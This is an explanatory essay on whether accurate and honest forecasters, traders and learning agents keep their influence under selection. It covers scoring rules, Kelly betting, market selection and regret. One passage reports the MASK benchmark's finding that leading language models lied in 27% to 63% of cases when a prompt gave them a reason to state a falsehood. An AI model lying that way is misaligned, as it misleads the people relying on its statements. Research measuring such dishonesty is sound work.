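# Do truthful agents survive selection in markets, debates, ensembles and training populations?

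## What truthfulness and survival mean here

Many systems that pool judgements base each participant's influence on past success. In a betting market, people who bet well have more money for later bets. A forecasting team can weight its members by their track records, and developers of AI systems keep and copy the models that score highest. Whether accurate and honest participants gain or lose influence depends largely on the selection rule, which determines how past payoffs translate into future influence.

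In a simple example, ten forecasters each start with a tenth of the influence over a joint forecast of rain. Each morning they state their probabilities of rain, and the joint forecast is the average, weighted by influence. Each evening an organiser multiplies each forecaster's influence by the probability they gave to the weather that occurred, then rescales the shares to add up to one. On the first morning nine forecasters say 50% and the tenth says 80%, so the joint forecast is 53%. It rains. The tenth forecaster's share rises from 10% to 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.53, or about 15.1%, and each of the others falls to about 9.4%. If all ten repeat their numbers the next morning, the joint forecast is 54.5%. If the first day had been dry, the tenth forecaster's share would have fallen to about 4.3%.

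This calculation does not include what the tenth forecaster believed. The forecaster may have said 80% after studying the clouds, as a guess or to stand out.

### Accurate, calibrated and honest

A forecaster is accurate if the probabilities it assigns are close to the true ones. It is calibrated if the events it assigns probability p happen a fraction p of the time. It is honest if it reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is accurate.

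A forecaster who always says 50% on tosses of a fair coin is accurate and calibrated, and she is also honest if she believes it. Suppose instead that each toss uses a coin drawn at random from a bag, where half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Ann cannot tell the coins apart, so she says 50% every time. She is honest, and she is calibrated because heads comes up half the time overall, but her forecasts carry no information about which kind of coin was drawn. Ben can tell the coins apart and correctly believes 80% or 20%, but he reports 95% or 5% because bold forecasts impress people. His reports are neither honest nor calibrated, even though his beliefs are accurate. Cara honestly reports what she believes, but her beliefs are badly wrong because she works from a list on which somebody has swapped the two kinds of coin, so she says 80% when the true chance is 20%.

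A fourth forecaster, Dan, has Cara's faulty list and lies about its contents. Where the list indicates 80%, he says 20%, so he is right about every coin. A rule based only on reports and outcomes must treat Dan the same as an expert who knows the coins and reports honestly. Selection therefore favours honesty only to the extent that honest reports earn more than the alternatives.

The distinction matters for AI systems because tests of factual knowledge can be mistaken for tests of honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in language models. They gave each model a prompt that supplied a reason to say something false about a fact. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and counted a lie when the earlier statement contradicted that belief. Ten leading models of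 early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This shows that a population of models can become more accurate without becoming more honest. It does not show that scale causes lying, since the models came from several makers with different training methods, and Ren and colleagues think design decisions and fine-tuning probably account for the better honesty scores.

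*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system "truthful" if its statements match the world and "honest" if they match its beliefs. Dan is truthful by that definition, but not in the stricter sense that requires both honesty and accuracy. The stricter sense fits the question of whether truthful agents persist.

### Shares, survival and replicator dynamics

An agent's influence can be its wealth, its weight in an average, or the number of copies of it in a population. In each case the agent holds a share of the total. It survives if that share does not go to zero, vanishes if it does, and dominates if the share goes to one.

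Economists define survival in slightly different ways. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) requires that, with probability one, a survivor's share stays above a fixed positive level from some time on. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) requires only that a trader's consumption does not tend to zero. A trader who swings forever between half the market and levels arbitrarily close to zero survives under the 2008 definition, but neither survives nor vanishes under the 2025 one. The 2008 paper also calls some survivors "negligible" because they keep returning to a given share of consumption, but so rarely that the fraction of time they spend there goes to zero. All of these definitions describe a limit, so a participant that is certain to vanish may still hold most of the influence for a very long time first.

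The simplest general selection rule is replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which each type's share grows in proportion to its payoff divided by the average payoff. If type i has share xᵢ and payoff fᵢ, its next share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ · fᵢ / f̄, where f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … is the average payoff.

Suppose 60% of agents report honestly and earn 2 each, while 40% exaggerate and earn 3 each. The average payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If each group's share is multiplied by its payoff divided by the average, the honest share falls to 0.6 × 2 / 2.4 = 50% after one round and, at the same payoffs, to 40% after two. If the payoffs were swapped, the honest share would rise from 60% to about 69% in the first round.

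The organiser of the rain forecasts uses this formula, with the probability given to the actual weather as the payoff. The calculation is the same as updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. Other systems may fit the formula less well. Blume and Easley complain that economists who study how traders learn from one another often adopt replicator dynamics "simply because it is there", when at best it describes imitation under special assumptions about what people can observe. A result derived from the formula applies to a real population only if influence there grows in proportion to relative payoff.

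### Scoring rules and relative entropy

Whether an honest report earns the most depends on the payment rule. Suppose a forecaster receives, in dollars, the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. She believes the chance of rain is 80% and reports it as r. Her expected payment is 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r, which is highest when r is 100%, so she expects to earn more by exaggerating than by reporting 80%.

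A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the distribution she believes the outcome comes from, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Some authors write scores as penalties and minimise them, which changes only the sign. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper and widely used. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score.

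For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is a penalty, the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when she reports honestly, at r = p. Any other report worsens her expected score by the square of its distance from p.

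The log score pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Her expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this expression in r is (p − r) / (r(1 − r)), positive below p and negative above it, so the honest report is again the unique best. The amount she loses by reporting something else is the relative entropy, which for any number of possible outcomes s is

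D(p‖q) = Σₛ pₛ ln(pₛ / qₛ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using the probabilities q when the true ones are p. It is zero only if q equals p. It differs from an ordinary distance because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) are generally unequal. It also has no upper limit. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), a forecaster who is certain and wrong incurs an infinite log penalty, whereas the worst possible Brier penalty on one question is 1.

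The organiser's rule for the rain forecasts increases a forecaster's influence in proportion to the probability she gave to what actually happened. Over a single day this rewards exaggeration, as the bad payment scheme does. But shares multiply from one day to the next, so the logarithm of a share is a running sum of log scores, and over many days a forecaster's position relative to the others depends on her total log score.

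Applied to the bent coins, the two rules give these long-run averages:

| Forecaster | Report when heads has an 80% chance | Honest | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful expert | 80% | yes | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| Dan | 80% | no | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| Ben | 95% | no | 0.183 | −0.640 |
| Ben, if bolder | 99% | no | 0.196 | −0.929 |
| Ann | 50% | yes | 0.250 | −0.693 |
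| Cara | 20% | yes | 0.520 | −1.332 |

Ben would score better if he reported honestly, as the theory of proper scoring rules implies, but he still beats Ann and Cara, who do report honestly. The theory compares the reports one forecaster could make, given her beliefs, while selection compares forecasters who know different things. Cara is the most extreme case, because according to her own beliefs her honest reports should earn an average log score of −0.500, but they earn −1.332.

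The choice between proper rules also matters. If Ben moves from 95% to 99%, he falls behind Ann on the log score but stays ahead of her on the Brier score. Selecting on the log score would therefore shift influence towards Ann, who is honest but uninformed, while selecting on the Brier score would shift it towards Ben, who is informed but exaggerates. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the guarantee also assumes a forecaster who maximises expected utility and whose utility is the score. It doesn't cover someone who wants above all to finish first.

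### Where the question comes from

Economists reached the question through the theory of the firm. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to maximise profits in the way textbooks assume. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that the economic system selects firms by realised profits, and that it does not matter "through what process of reasoning or motivation" they earned them. In one illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving. An onlooker might well call those drivers wise, although none of them chose with any foresight.

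In Alchian's account, survivors need only be better than their actual competitors, "even if all the competitors loaf", so they may not be good at anything in absolute terms. He also gave luck a large role, which he illustrated with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long record of success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many competitors started.

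Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953. He argued that firms that happen to act as informed maximisers prosper while others lose resources, so economists may largely accept the assumption of profit maximisation. He reasoned similarly that speculators can generally destabilise prices only by buying high and selling low, which loses them money. In a passage that Waldmann (1987) and coauthors quote, he allowed for an exception in which professionals might profit while "a changing body of amateurs" kept losing larger sums. Poor forecasting would then persist even though each amateur eventually left the market, because newcomers would replace the losers.

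In 1964, Paul Cootner argued explicitly that any group consistently better than average at forecasting stock prices would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", bringing the price closer to the true value (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Blume and Easley named this idea the market selection hypothesis. When they and others put it into equations, it held in some markets but not in others.

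Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have a similar hope for competition between models. If two models argue against each other before a judge, the honest one might win more often because its opponent has to defend falsehoods. If so, training on the verdicts would strengthen honesty.

### Two questions

Cootner's sentence makes two claims, that good forecasters gain influence and that the combined forecast improves as a result. They need separate treatment because a group's forecast can be right even when no member's is. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, list three ways a market can predict well. It can balance its traders' differing beliefs, let traders learn from prices what others know, or shift wealth to the traders with better information, which is the only one of the three that depends on who survives.

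Balancing and selection can even work against each other. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day, one forecaster always says 60%, and another always says 80%. If they begin with equal influence, their joint forecast is exactly right. Both are ten points off, but the relative entropy is 0.022 for the first and 0.028 for the second. Under the organiser's multiplying rule, the share of the forecaster with the lower relative entropy goes to one, so selection makes the joint forecast worse by moving it from 70% to 60%.

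Truthful participants can survive without the combined answer staying accurate. If the true chance of rain is 80%, and a rule keeps each of the ten original forecasters at a tenth of the influence whatever they earn, the one who says 80% survives indefinitely but the joint forecast stays at 53%.

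## How betting markets move wealth to accurate participants

The organiser of the rain forecasts multiplied each forecaster's influence by the probability they had given to the actual weather. A betting market can produce the same shares without an organiser if the bettors choose their stakes in a particular way.

### The stake, the price and the new wealth

Suppose a bettor can stake money on an event at even odds and correctly believes that it has a 60% chance of happening. Betting everything each time maximises her expected wealth, but she has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets, because she must win all ten. If she stakes half her wealth each time, a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so over many rounds her wealth shrinks by about 3% a round. If she stakes a fifth, her wealth grows by about 2% a round, the fastest rate that any fixed fraction achieves.

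The Kelly stake in this case is a fifth of the bettor's wealth. As *KellyBench* (2026) recounts, John Kelly showed in 1956 that the strategy with the highest expected logarithm of wealth also has the highest long-run growth rate. A Kelly bettor follows that strategy.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when everyone in a market bets this way. The traders bet through a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, at a price m between 0 and 1. A trader who stakes a fraction f of her wealth on the event multiplies her wealth by 1 + f(1 − m)/m if it happens and by 1 − f if it does not. If she believes the chance is p, she chooses f to maximise

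p ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the slope to zero gives f = (p − m)/(1 − m) when p is above the price. When p is below the price she bets against the event, and the same calculation gives a stake of (m − p)/m. Putting either stake back into the payoffs leads to the same result:

- if the event happens, new wealth = old wealth × p/m;
- if it does not, new wealth = old wealth × (1 − p)/(1 − m).

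The price follows from the fact that every dollar one trader wins comes from another. Measure wealth so that the total is 1, and let trader i have wealth wᵢ and belief pᵢ. If the event happens, the new wealths add up to (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)/m. This sum must still be 1, so

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The price is therefore the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. This exact formula depends on Kelly betting. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the weighted average as a benchmark, because prices can depart from the average belief when traders have different budgets or attitudes to risk.

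The wealth formula also implies that traders have a reason to bet honestly. A trader's expected log growth equals the expected log score of the probability she bets on, minus a term that depends only on the price. Since the log score is proper, she maximizes her expected log growth by betting on what she believes. This assumes, as Beygelzimer and colleagues do, that traders ignore their own effect on the price. A trader who owns much of the wealth would do slightly better by understating her disagreement with the others, because large stakes worsen her odds.

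### Bayes' rule, replicator dynamics and multiplicative weights

If the event happens, trader i's new share is

wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …).

This is Bayes' rule if wᵢ is the prior probability that trader i's model is right. The price is then the forecast of a statistician whose beliefs about the models match the wealth distribution.

Beygelzimer and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs about an event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds. By then, wealth was concentrated among traders who put the probability at about two thirds, and its distribution almost perfectly matched what a Bayesian would believe after seeing those 15 results. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the event's observed frequency, even though no trader's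 beliefs changed.

Like the organiser's rule, the formula is the replicator equation, here with the price as the average payoff. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) derives this correspondence in general and describes Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of replicator dynamics. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) explains that a type's payoff in an evolving population may depend on which other types are present, whereas the payoff in Bayes' rule is only the probability of the data under a model. The guarantees below rely on this simpler payoff, so they do not cover every population that follows the replicator equation.

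Computer scientists call the same update a multiplicative-weights algorithm. These algorithms combine the advice of several experts, and after every round they multiply each expert's weight by e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's loss in that round and η is a constant. If η = 1 and L = −ln p, where p is the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, the multiplier is p.

### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

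This connection gives a guarantee that holds even if no trader knows the true probabilities. Let L be the market's total log loss over T rounds, which is the sum of −ln of the probability that the price gave to each actual outcome. Let Lᵢ be the same sum for trader i's beliefs. In each round, trader i's wealth is multiplied by her probability for the outcome divided by the market's. Multiplying these ratios together gives

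final share of trader i = wᵢ · exp(L − Lᵢ),

where wᵢ is her starting share. No share can exceed 1, so taking logarithms gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

The difference L − Lᵢ is the market's regret relative to trader i, and the bound holds for every trader, including the best. With ten equally rich traders, the market's total log loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. Over 1,000 rounds, that averages about 0.0023 per round. Starting with a million equally rich traders raises the limit only to 13.8.

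The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them, as Beygelzimer and colleagues point out. But the bound only compares the price with the participants' forecasts, so if all of them forecast badly, the price can be just as inaccurate.

### Why a trader with true probabilities survives

Now suppose that one trader does know the true chance p in each round. If her share is r, it becomes rp/m with probability p and r(1 − p)/(1 − m) with probability 1 − p. The expected value of one divided by her new share is

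p · m/(pr) + (1 − p) · (1 − m)/((1 − p)r) = (m + 1 − m)/r = 1/r.

The inverse of her share is therefore a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is also a martingale. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, cannot borrow, and stops if he reaches $10. His expected money remains $1, so his chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Jean Ville in 1939.

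The trader's share falls to a tenth of its starting value exactly when its inverse grows tenfold, so the chance that this ever happens is at most 10%. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth is at most 1%. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) suggests imagining a bettor who restarts the game many times and follows each run forever. The share would ever fall to a tenth in at most 10% of those runs. The chance of falling to 1/k of the starting share goes to zero as k grows, so the trader survives with probability one.

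Her opponents can use any betting rule as long as they do not know the outcomes in advance. The true chance may also change from round to round, as long as she knows each new value. She may not end up with all the wealth, because a second trader with the same true beliefs would also keep a share. Easley and colleagues prove a similar survival result for a trader who learns by Bayes' rule and whose candidate models include the true one.

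Her bets also correct the price. In each round, the expected logarithm of her share rises by D(p‖m), the relative entropy between the true chance p and the price m. Her share cannot exceed 1, so the expected sum of these gains is at most ln(1/r), where r is her starting share. The price therefore cannot stay wrong by a fixed amount forever. *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) uses a related argument to show, under mild conditions, that the squared errors of the market's forecast have a finite sum when some trader uses a strategy that guarantees survival.

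### Two traders and a true chance of 60%

Suppose the true chance of an event is 60% in every round. One trader believes 60%, the other believes 70%, and each has $50. The market price starts at 65%. The accurate trader stakes $3.85 against the event, and the other stakes $7.14 on it. The accurate trader loses $3.85 in 60% of cases and wins $7.14 in the other 40%, for an average gain of about 55 cents.

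Her expected log advantage is the other trader's relative entropy:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226 a round.

After 100 rounds this adds up to 2.26. If the event has happened exactly 60 times, she has about 9.6 times as much money as her opponent, and the price has fallen to about 61%. But if it has happened 66 or more times, which has a chance of about 13%, she has less money than her opponent. After 500 rounds, the chance that she has less is about 1%.

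*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) simulated this kind of contest using a game that a team wins by reaching 100 points with a lead of at least two. Models bet against each other on the winner throughout the game. When each team had a 50% chance of winning any point, the correct model finished richer than a model that used 53% in only 55.1% of 10,000 games. When the true chance was 53% and the wrong model used 50%, the correct model finished richer in 76.3% of games. A third wrong model started from the right chance but gave some weight to the last ten points, and it lost to the correct model in 96% of games. A model that keeps changing its forecast without good reason makes many bad bets in a single game, while a model with a constant error may lose little money before the game ends.

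The timing of forecasts also affects the bankroll. In another example from Beuoy, Bob gives the home team chances of 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% at the start of the four quarters of a basketball game, and Alice gives 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Their average Brier scores are identical whichever team wins. But in a running Kelly contest, Bob loses $9.45 of his $50 to Alice, because his forecasts from the second quarter on match the ones she made a quarter earlier.

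If the accurate trader leaves the market, the best remaining one still wins. Suppose a trader who believes 55% takes her place, while the true chance stays at 60% and the opponent still believes 70%. The new trader's relative entropy is 0.0051, against the opponent's 0.0226, so her share of the wealth goes to one and the price settles at 55%. The price started closer to the truth, at 62.5%, as did the joint forecast of the two rain forecasters who said 60% and 80%. This is consistent with the regret bound, which guarantees only that the market will do nearly as well as its best trader.

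### Traders who spend as well as bet

The Kelly bettors above reinvest everything. Economists usually assume that people also spend some of their wealth, so an accurate trader might lose her share of total wealth by spending too much. They measure a trader's patience by a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which is the weight she gives to satisfaction one period from now relative to satisfaction today.

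In one model described by Blume and Easley, traders value consumption by its logarithm and can bet on every possible outcome. Each spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth in every period and divides the rest among the outcomes in proportion to her beliefs. Her wealth then follows the Kelly formula multiplied by β. Its long-run growth relative to other traders' wealth depends on her survival index,

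sᵢ = ln βᵢ − D(p‖pᵢ),

where D(p‖pᵢ) is the relative entropy of her beliefs. A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes. When all traders are equally patient, the least accurate ones vanish first and only those with the lowest relative entropy can remain.

The same theorem holds for many other attitudes to risk. A trader buys consumption for each possible future until its price matches the extra satisfaction she expects from it, which depends on her patience, the probability she gives to that future, and her marginal utility (the value to her of a little more consumption). As history unfolds, the trader with the lower index has given less and less weight to what happened, relative to the other trader. Because both face the same prices, her marginal utility must grow without limit relative to the other trader's. Total consumption has an upper bound, so the other trader's marginal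 utility cannot fall to zero. The first trader's must therefore go to infinity, which means that her consumption goes to zero. The shape of her utility function affects only how much she consumes along the way.

Blume and Easley (1992) studied traders who all save by the same rule and found that someone who maximises expected log wealth eventually owns everything. If nobody does so, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, reached a more optimistic result by letting traders choose how much to save. He showed that, among traders with the same discount factor, the market drives out those who predict inaccurately. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to every allocation in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Equilibria in complete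 markets have this property, so when total consumption is bounded, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in these markets.

Blume and Easley give an intuition for the case where the same random draw repeats forever and each trader has a fixed belief about its chances. A trader who thinks an outcome has a 60% chance is certain that it will occur 60% of the time in the long run, while one who thinks it has a 70% chance is certain of 70%. Each is willing to trade all her consumption in futures she considers impossible for more in the futures she expects. Only the trader with correct beliefs has bought consumption in the future that occurs.

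*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists complete markets, a common discount factor and bounded total consumption as conditions for wealth to move to the more accurate traders. This result can fail if some bets are unavailable or the less accurate traders are more patient.

Traders can also tie. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50% and two equally patient traders, who start with equal wealth, believe it is 40% and 60%. Their relative entropies are equal, so neither has a lasting advantage. The second trader's wealth divided by the first's is 1.5 raised to the number of times the event has happened minus the number of times it has not. This difference is a random walk that reaches ever greater distances from zero but keeps returning to it. Each trader therefore owns nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others, and Blume and Easley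 show that these swings never stop. The price starts at 50% but later spends most of its time close to 40% or 60%.

### When accurate forecasters lose money

On today's largest prediction markets, better forecasts often don't make money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which AI systems traded on their forecasts. All of them lost money, although several had forecast better than the market by standard scoring rules. This is partly because exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket match individual buy and sell orders, so traders pay fees, face a gap between buying and selling prices, and move the price against themselves when they trade.

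Bettors can lose money even without these costs. In one example from Gu and colleagues, three outcomes have true chances of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster believes 64%, 32% and 4%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better Brier score. If she bets by the Kelly rule, her expected loss is still 28% of her stake. She gave only 4% to the most likely outcome while the market gave it 10%, so her expected log score is −2.73 against the market's −2.09. Kelly betting rewards a better log score, so doing better on another scoring rule does not guarantee a profit.

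Gu and colleagues also simulated trades at historical prices for 94,453 forecasts by 18 leading AI models. In their main comparison of five forecasters, the reported returns imply that full Kelly betting lost nearly the whole bankroll for four, including two that had beaten the market on the Brier score. For the fifth, it multiplied the money more than thirteenfold, with a very wide margin of error. They attribute the instability to Kelly's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. Selection by full Kelly wealth would have eliminated two of the more accurate forecasters because their occasional large errors lost so much money.

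They instead propose matching the stake to the scoring rule on which the forecaster outperforms the price. For the Brier score, this means buying contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. They prove that, if trading costs are small enough, such bets are profitable in expectation whenever the forecast has a better expected score than the price.

### Fractional Kelly betting

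Professional gamblers have an older remedy, which is to stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. According to *KellyBench*, the horse-racing bettor Bill Benter did this to reduce the damage from errors in his estimates. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that it has an exact interpretation in terms of belief. The reduced stake is

λ(p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m.

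A fractional Kelly bettor therefore bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor who has moved her belief part of the way towards the price. If she believes 70%, the price is 60% and λ is one half, she bets as if she believed 65%. This is reasonable if she thinks the price contains information she lacks. If her belief is based on 20 observations and she thinks the price reflects 80 others, a standard Bayesian calculation gives λ = 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2.

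Deferring to the crowd is often wise. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the plain average of all forecasts in an online contest called ProbabilitySports beat 99.7% of the participants. They also suggest that a bettor can learn the right fraction by treating her own belief and the price as two competing experts. If she starts with equal weight on both, the regret bound ensures she never loses more than half her wealth.

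Under fractional betting, the price becomes an average of traders' beliefs weighted by λ times wealth, so confident traders influence it more than equally rich cautious ones. Wealth also moves more slowly. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100 traders who all used λ = 0.2, wealth after 150 rounds was much more evenly spread than Bayes' rule would imply. The price remained volatile and behaved like an average of past outcomes weighted toward recent ones.

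The slower movement can preserve useful disagreement. If the traders who believe 55% and 70% when the truth is 60% both stake half the Kelly amount, neither vanishes. When the first owns nearly everything, the price is close to 55% and the second bets as if she believed 62.5%. That is closer to the truth than the price, so her share tends to grow. When she owns nearly everything, the first trader has the same advantage. The price keeps moving but averages about 57% in the long run, closer to the truth than the 55% that full Kelly betting produces. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* studies this possibility more generally. If traders let the market's consensus influence their beliefs, the market can keep some of the accuracy it gains when opposite errors cancel out.

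## Which learning agents outlast the others

Most of the traders discussed so far never change their beliefs. Real forecasters learn from outcomes, so two traders who start out ignorant may both become accurate. Easley and colleagues asked whether both keep their wealth. They studied Kelly bettors in a complete market where every outcome is drawn from the same distribution, and compared the Bayesian learners of economic theory with the "no-regret" algorithms of computer science.

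### Two ways to learn a 70% chance

Suppose an event has a 70% chance in every round and nobody knows this. A Bayesian trader starts with three models, say 60%, 70% and 80%, and gives each a weight of one third. She bets on their weighted average, which is 70% at first. If the event happens, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 29%, 33% and 38%, and she next bets on 71%. Nearly all the weight eventually moves to the model with the lowest relative entropy, here the true 70% model, just as wealth does among Kelly bettors.

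Her wealth is the same as if she had split her money equally among three Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs and let each keep its own winnings. She therefore always has at least a third of what she would have had if she had known the true chance from the start.

A no-regret learner does not need a list of candidate models. Its regret is the log wealth that the best fixed bet, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, minus the log wealth the learner actually earned. *Agentic Markets* (2025) calls an algorithm no-regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds goes to zero. One example is Laplace's rule, which bets as if an event that has happened k times in n rounds has probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) of happening next. Its regret after T rounds never exceeds ln(T + 1), whatever the outcomes.

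Bayesian and no-regret learners overlap. Easley and colleagues note that exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, can be understood as Bayesian learning with a uniform prior over every possible probability. For a yes-or-no event, this gives Laplace's rule. The two kinds of learner differ mainly in how much they assume in advance.

### Regret decides who survives

Because both learners' regrets use the same hindsight benchmark, it cancels when one compares their wealth:

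ln(wealth of A / wealth of B) = regret of B − regret of A + ln(starting wealth of A / starting wealth of B).

This equation holds after every round and leads to the main theorem of Easley and colleagues, that an agent survives if and only if its regret stays within an additive constant of every competitor's. Staying within a constant factor is not enough. If one learner's regret grows like ln T and another's like 2 ln T, both are no-regret learners, but the first becomes about T times as rich as the second.

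Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the hindsight benchmark fits the observed frequencies, which differ from the true probabilities by chance. Her expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of possible outcomes, so it is about 0.5 for a yes-or-no event. The Bayesian with three models has at most ln 3, or about 1.1, more regret than this trader. The Bayesian's expected regret therefore stays below a constant however long the market runs, as does that of any Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the true one.

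Logarithmic regret is very good by the usual standards of computer science. Suppose the event happens in exactly 7,000 of the first 10,000 rounds. The no-regret learner, which uses Laplace's rule, then forecasts 70.0% and has a regret of about 4.5, less than 0.0005 a round. But the Bayesian's regret is only 1.1, so if they began with equal wealth, she is now 29 times as rich and the learner owns 3.3% of the total. At the same frequency, its share after a million rounds is 0.34%. The share shrinks toward zero even though the learner's forecasts converge to the truth. The market price stays accurate because the Bayesian's forecasts are also accurate.

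Easley and colleagues simulated a similar contest between a Bayesian and UCB (upper confidence bound), a no-regret algorithm that picks one model each round and tests the less promising ones less and less often. Both learners considered chances of 60%, 70% and 80%. The true chance was 70%, and the Bayesian drove UCB out.

They also matched two Bayesians against each other, one with those three models and the other with a fourth model, 50%, added. Both survived, as the theorem implies, but the one with fewer models stayed richer. Each Bayesian's wealth eventually equals that of a perfectly informed trader multiplied by the weight she first gave the true model. If each starts with equal weights on her models, those weights are one third and one quarter, so the wealth shares settle at about 57% and 43%. Two UCB learners with the same two lists of models ended up with comparable wealth, because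 their continued random testing erased the early gap.

*Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) shows why the theorem requires a comparison with every competitor. In its market, a trader who always copies the most successful rival can vanish even though the rivals she copies survive. Suppose she joins the earlier pair, who believe 40% and 60% when the true chance is 50%, and copies whichever of them is ahead. In the round when the lead changes, she is still betting with the old leader. Her bet gives the outcome a probability of 40% and the new leader's gives it 60%, so she loses a third of her wealth relative to the richest trader. After ten changes, her wealth relative to the leader's is 1.7% of what it would have been without those losses. The lead never stops changing, so she eventually vanishes.

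### When the true model is missing

A Bayesian whose list of models leaves out the truth fares much worse. Her weights converge to the closest model on the list, and she then loses a fixed amount of log wealth per round on average, equal to the relative entropy of the truth with respect to that model. Her regret grows linearly, so every no-regret learner eventually drives her out. This happens even if a mixture of her models matches the truth exactly, because Bayesian updating moves her towards a single model.

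The process can be slow if her error is small. Easley and colleagues estimated how long a Bayesian can expect to hold more than half the wealth if her best model is wrong by ε. The time is at most of order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, 1/ε³ against one with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows like √T. For an error of one percentage point, these bounds are 10,000, 1 million and 100 million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

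In their simulation of this case, the event's true chance was again 70%. The Bayesian considered 80%, 90% and 30%, while a UCB learner considered 70%, 90% and 30%. Over the second half of a million rounds, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time, but during the first 10,000 rounds the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time. Much of this delay occurs because the UCB learner loses wealth while testing bad models. If the event happened in exactly 210 of the first 300 rounds, a learner using Laplace's rule would already be about 900 times as rich as the same Bayesian.

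A Bayesian can also protect herself by learning more slowly. In *Under-reaction*, Massari (2025) studied a trader who moves only part of the way from her old weights to the ones Bayes' rule prescribes. Massari proved that no sequence of outcomes makes her vanish against a Bayesian with the same finite list of models, although economists often treat such under-reaction as a bias that markets should punish. If the list contains the truth, she learns it at a comparable rate and both survive. If the list omits the truth and some mixture of its models is better than any single one, she drives the Bayesian out, provided she under-reacts strongly enough.

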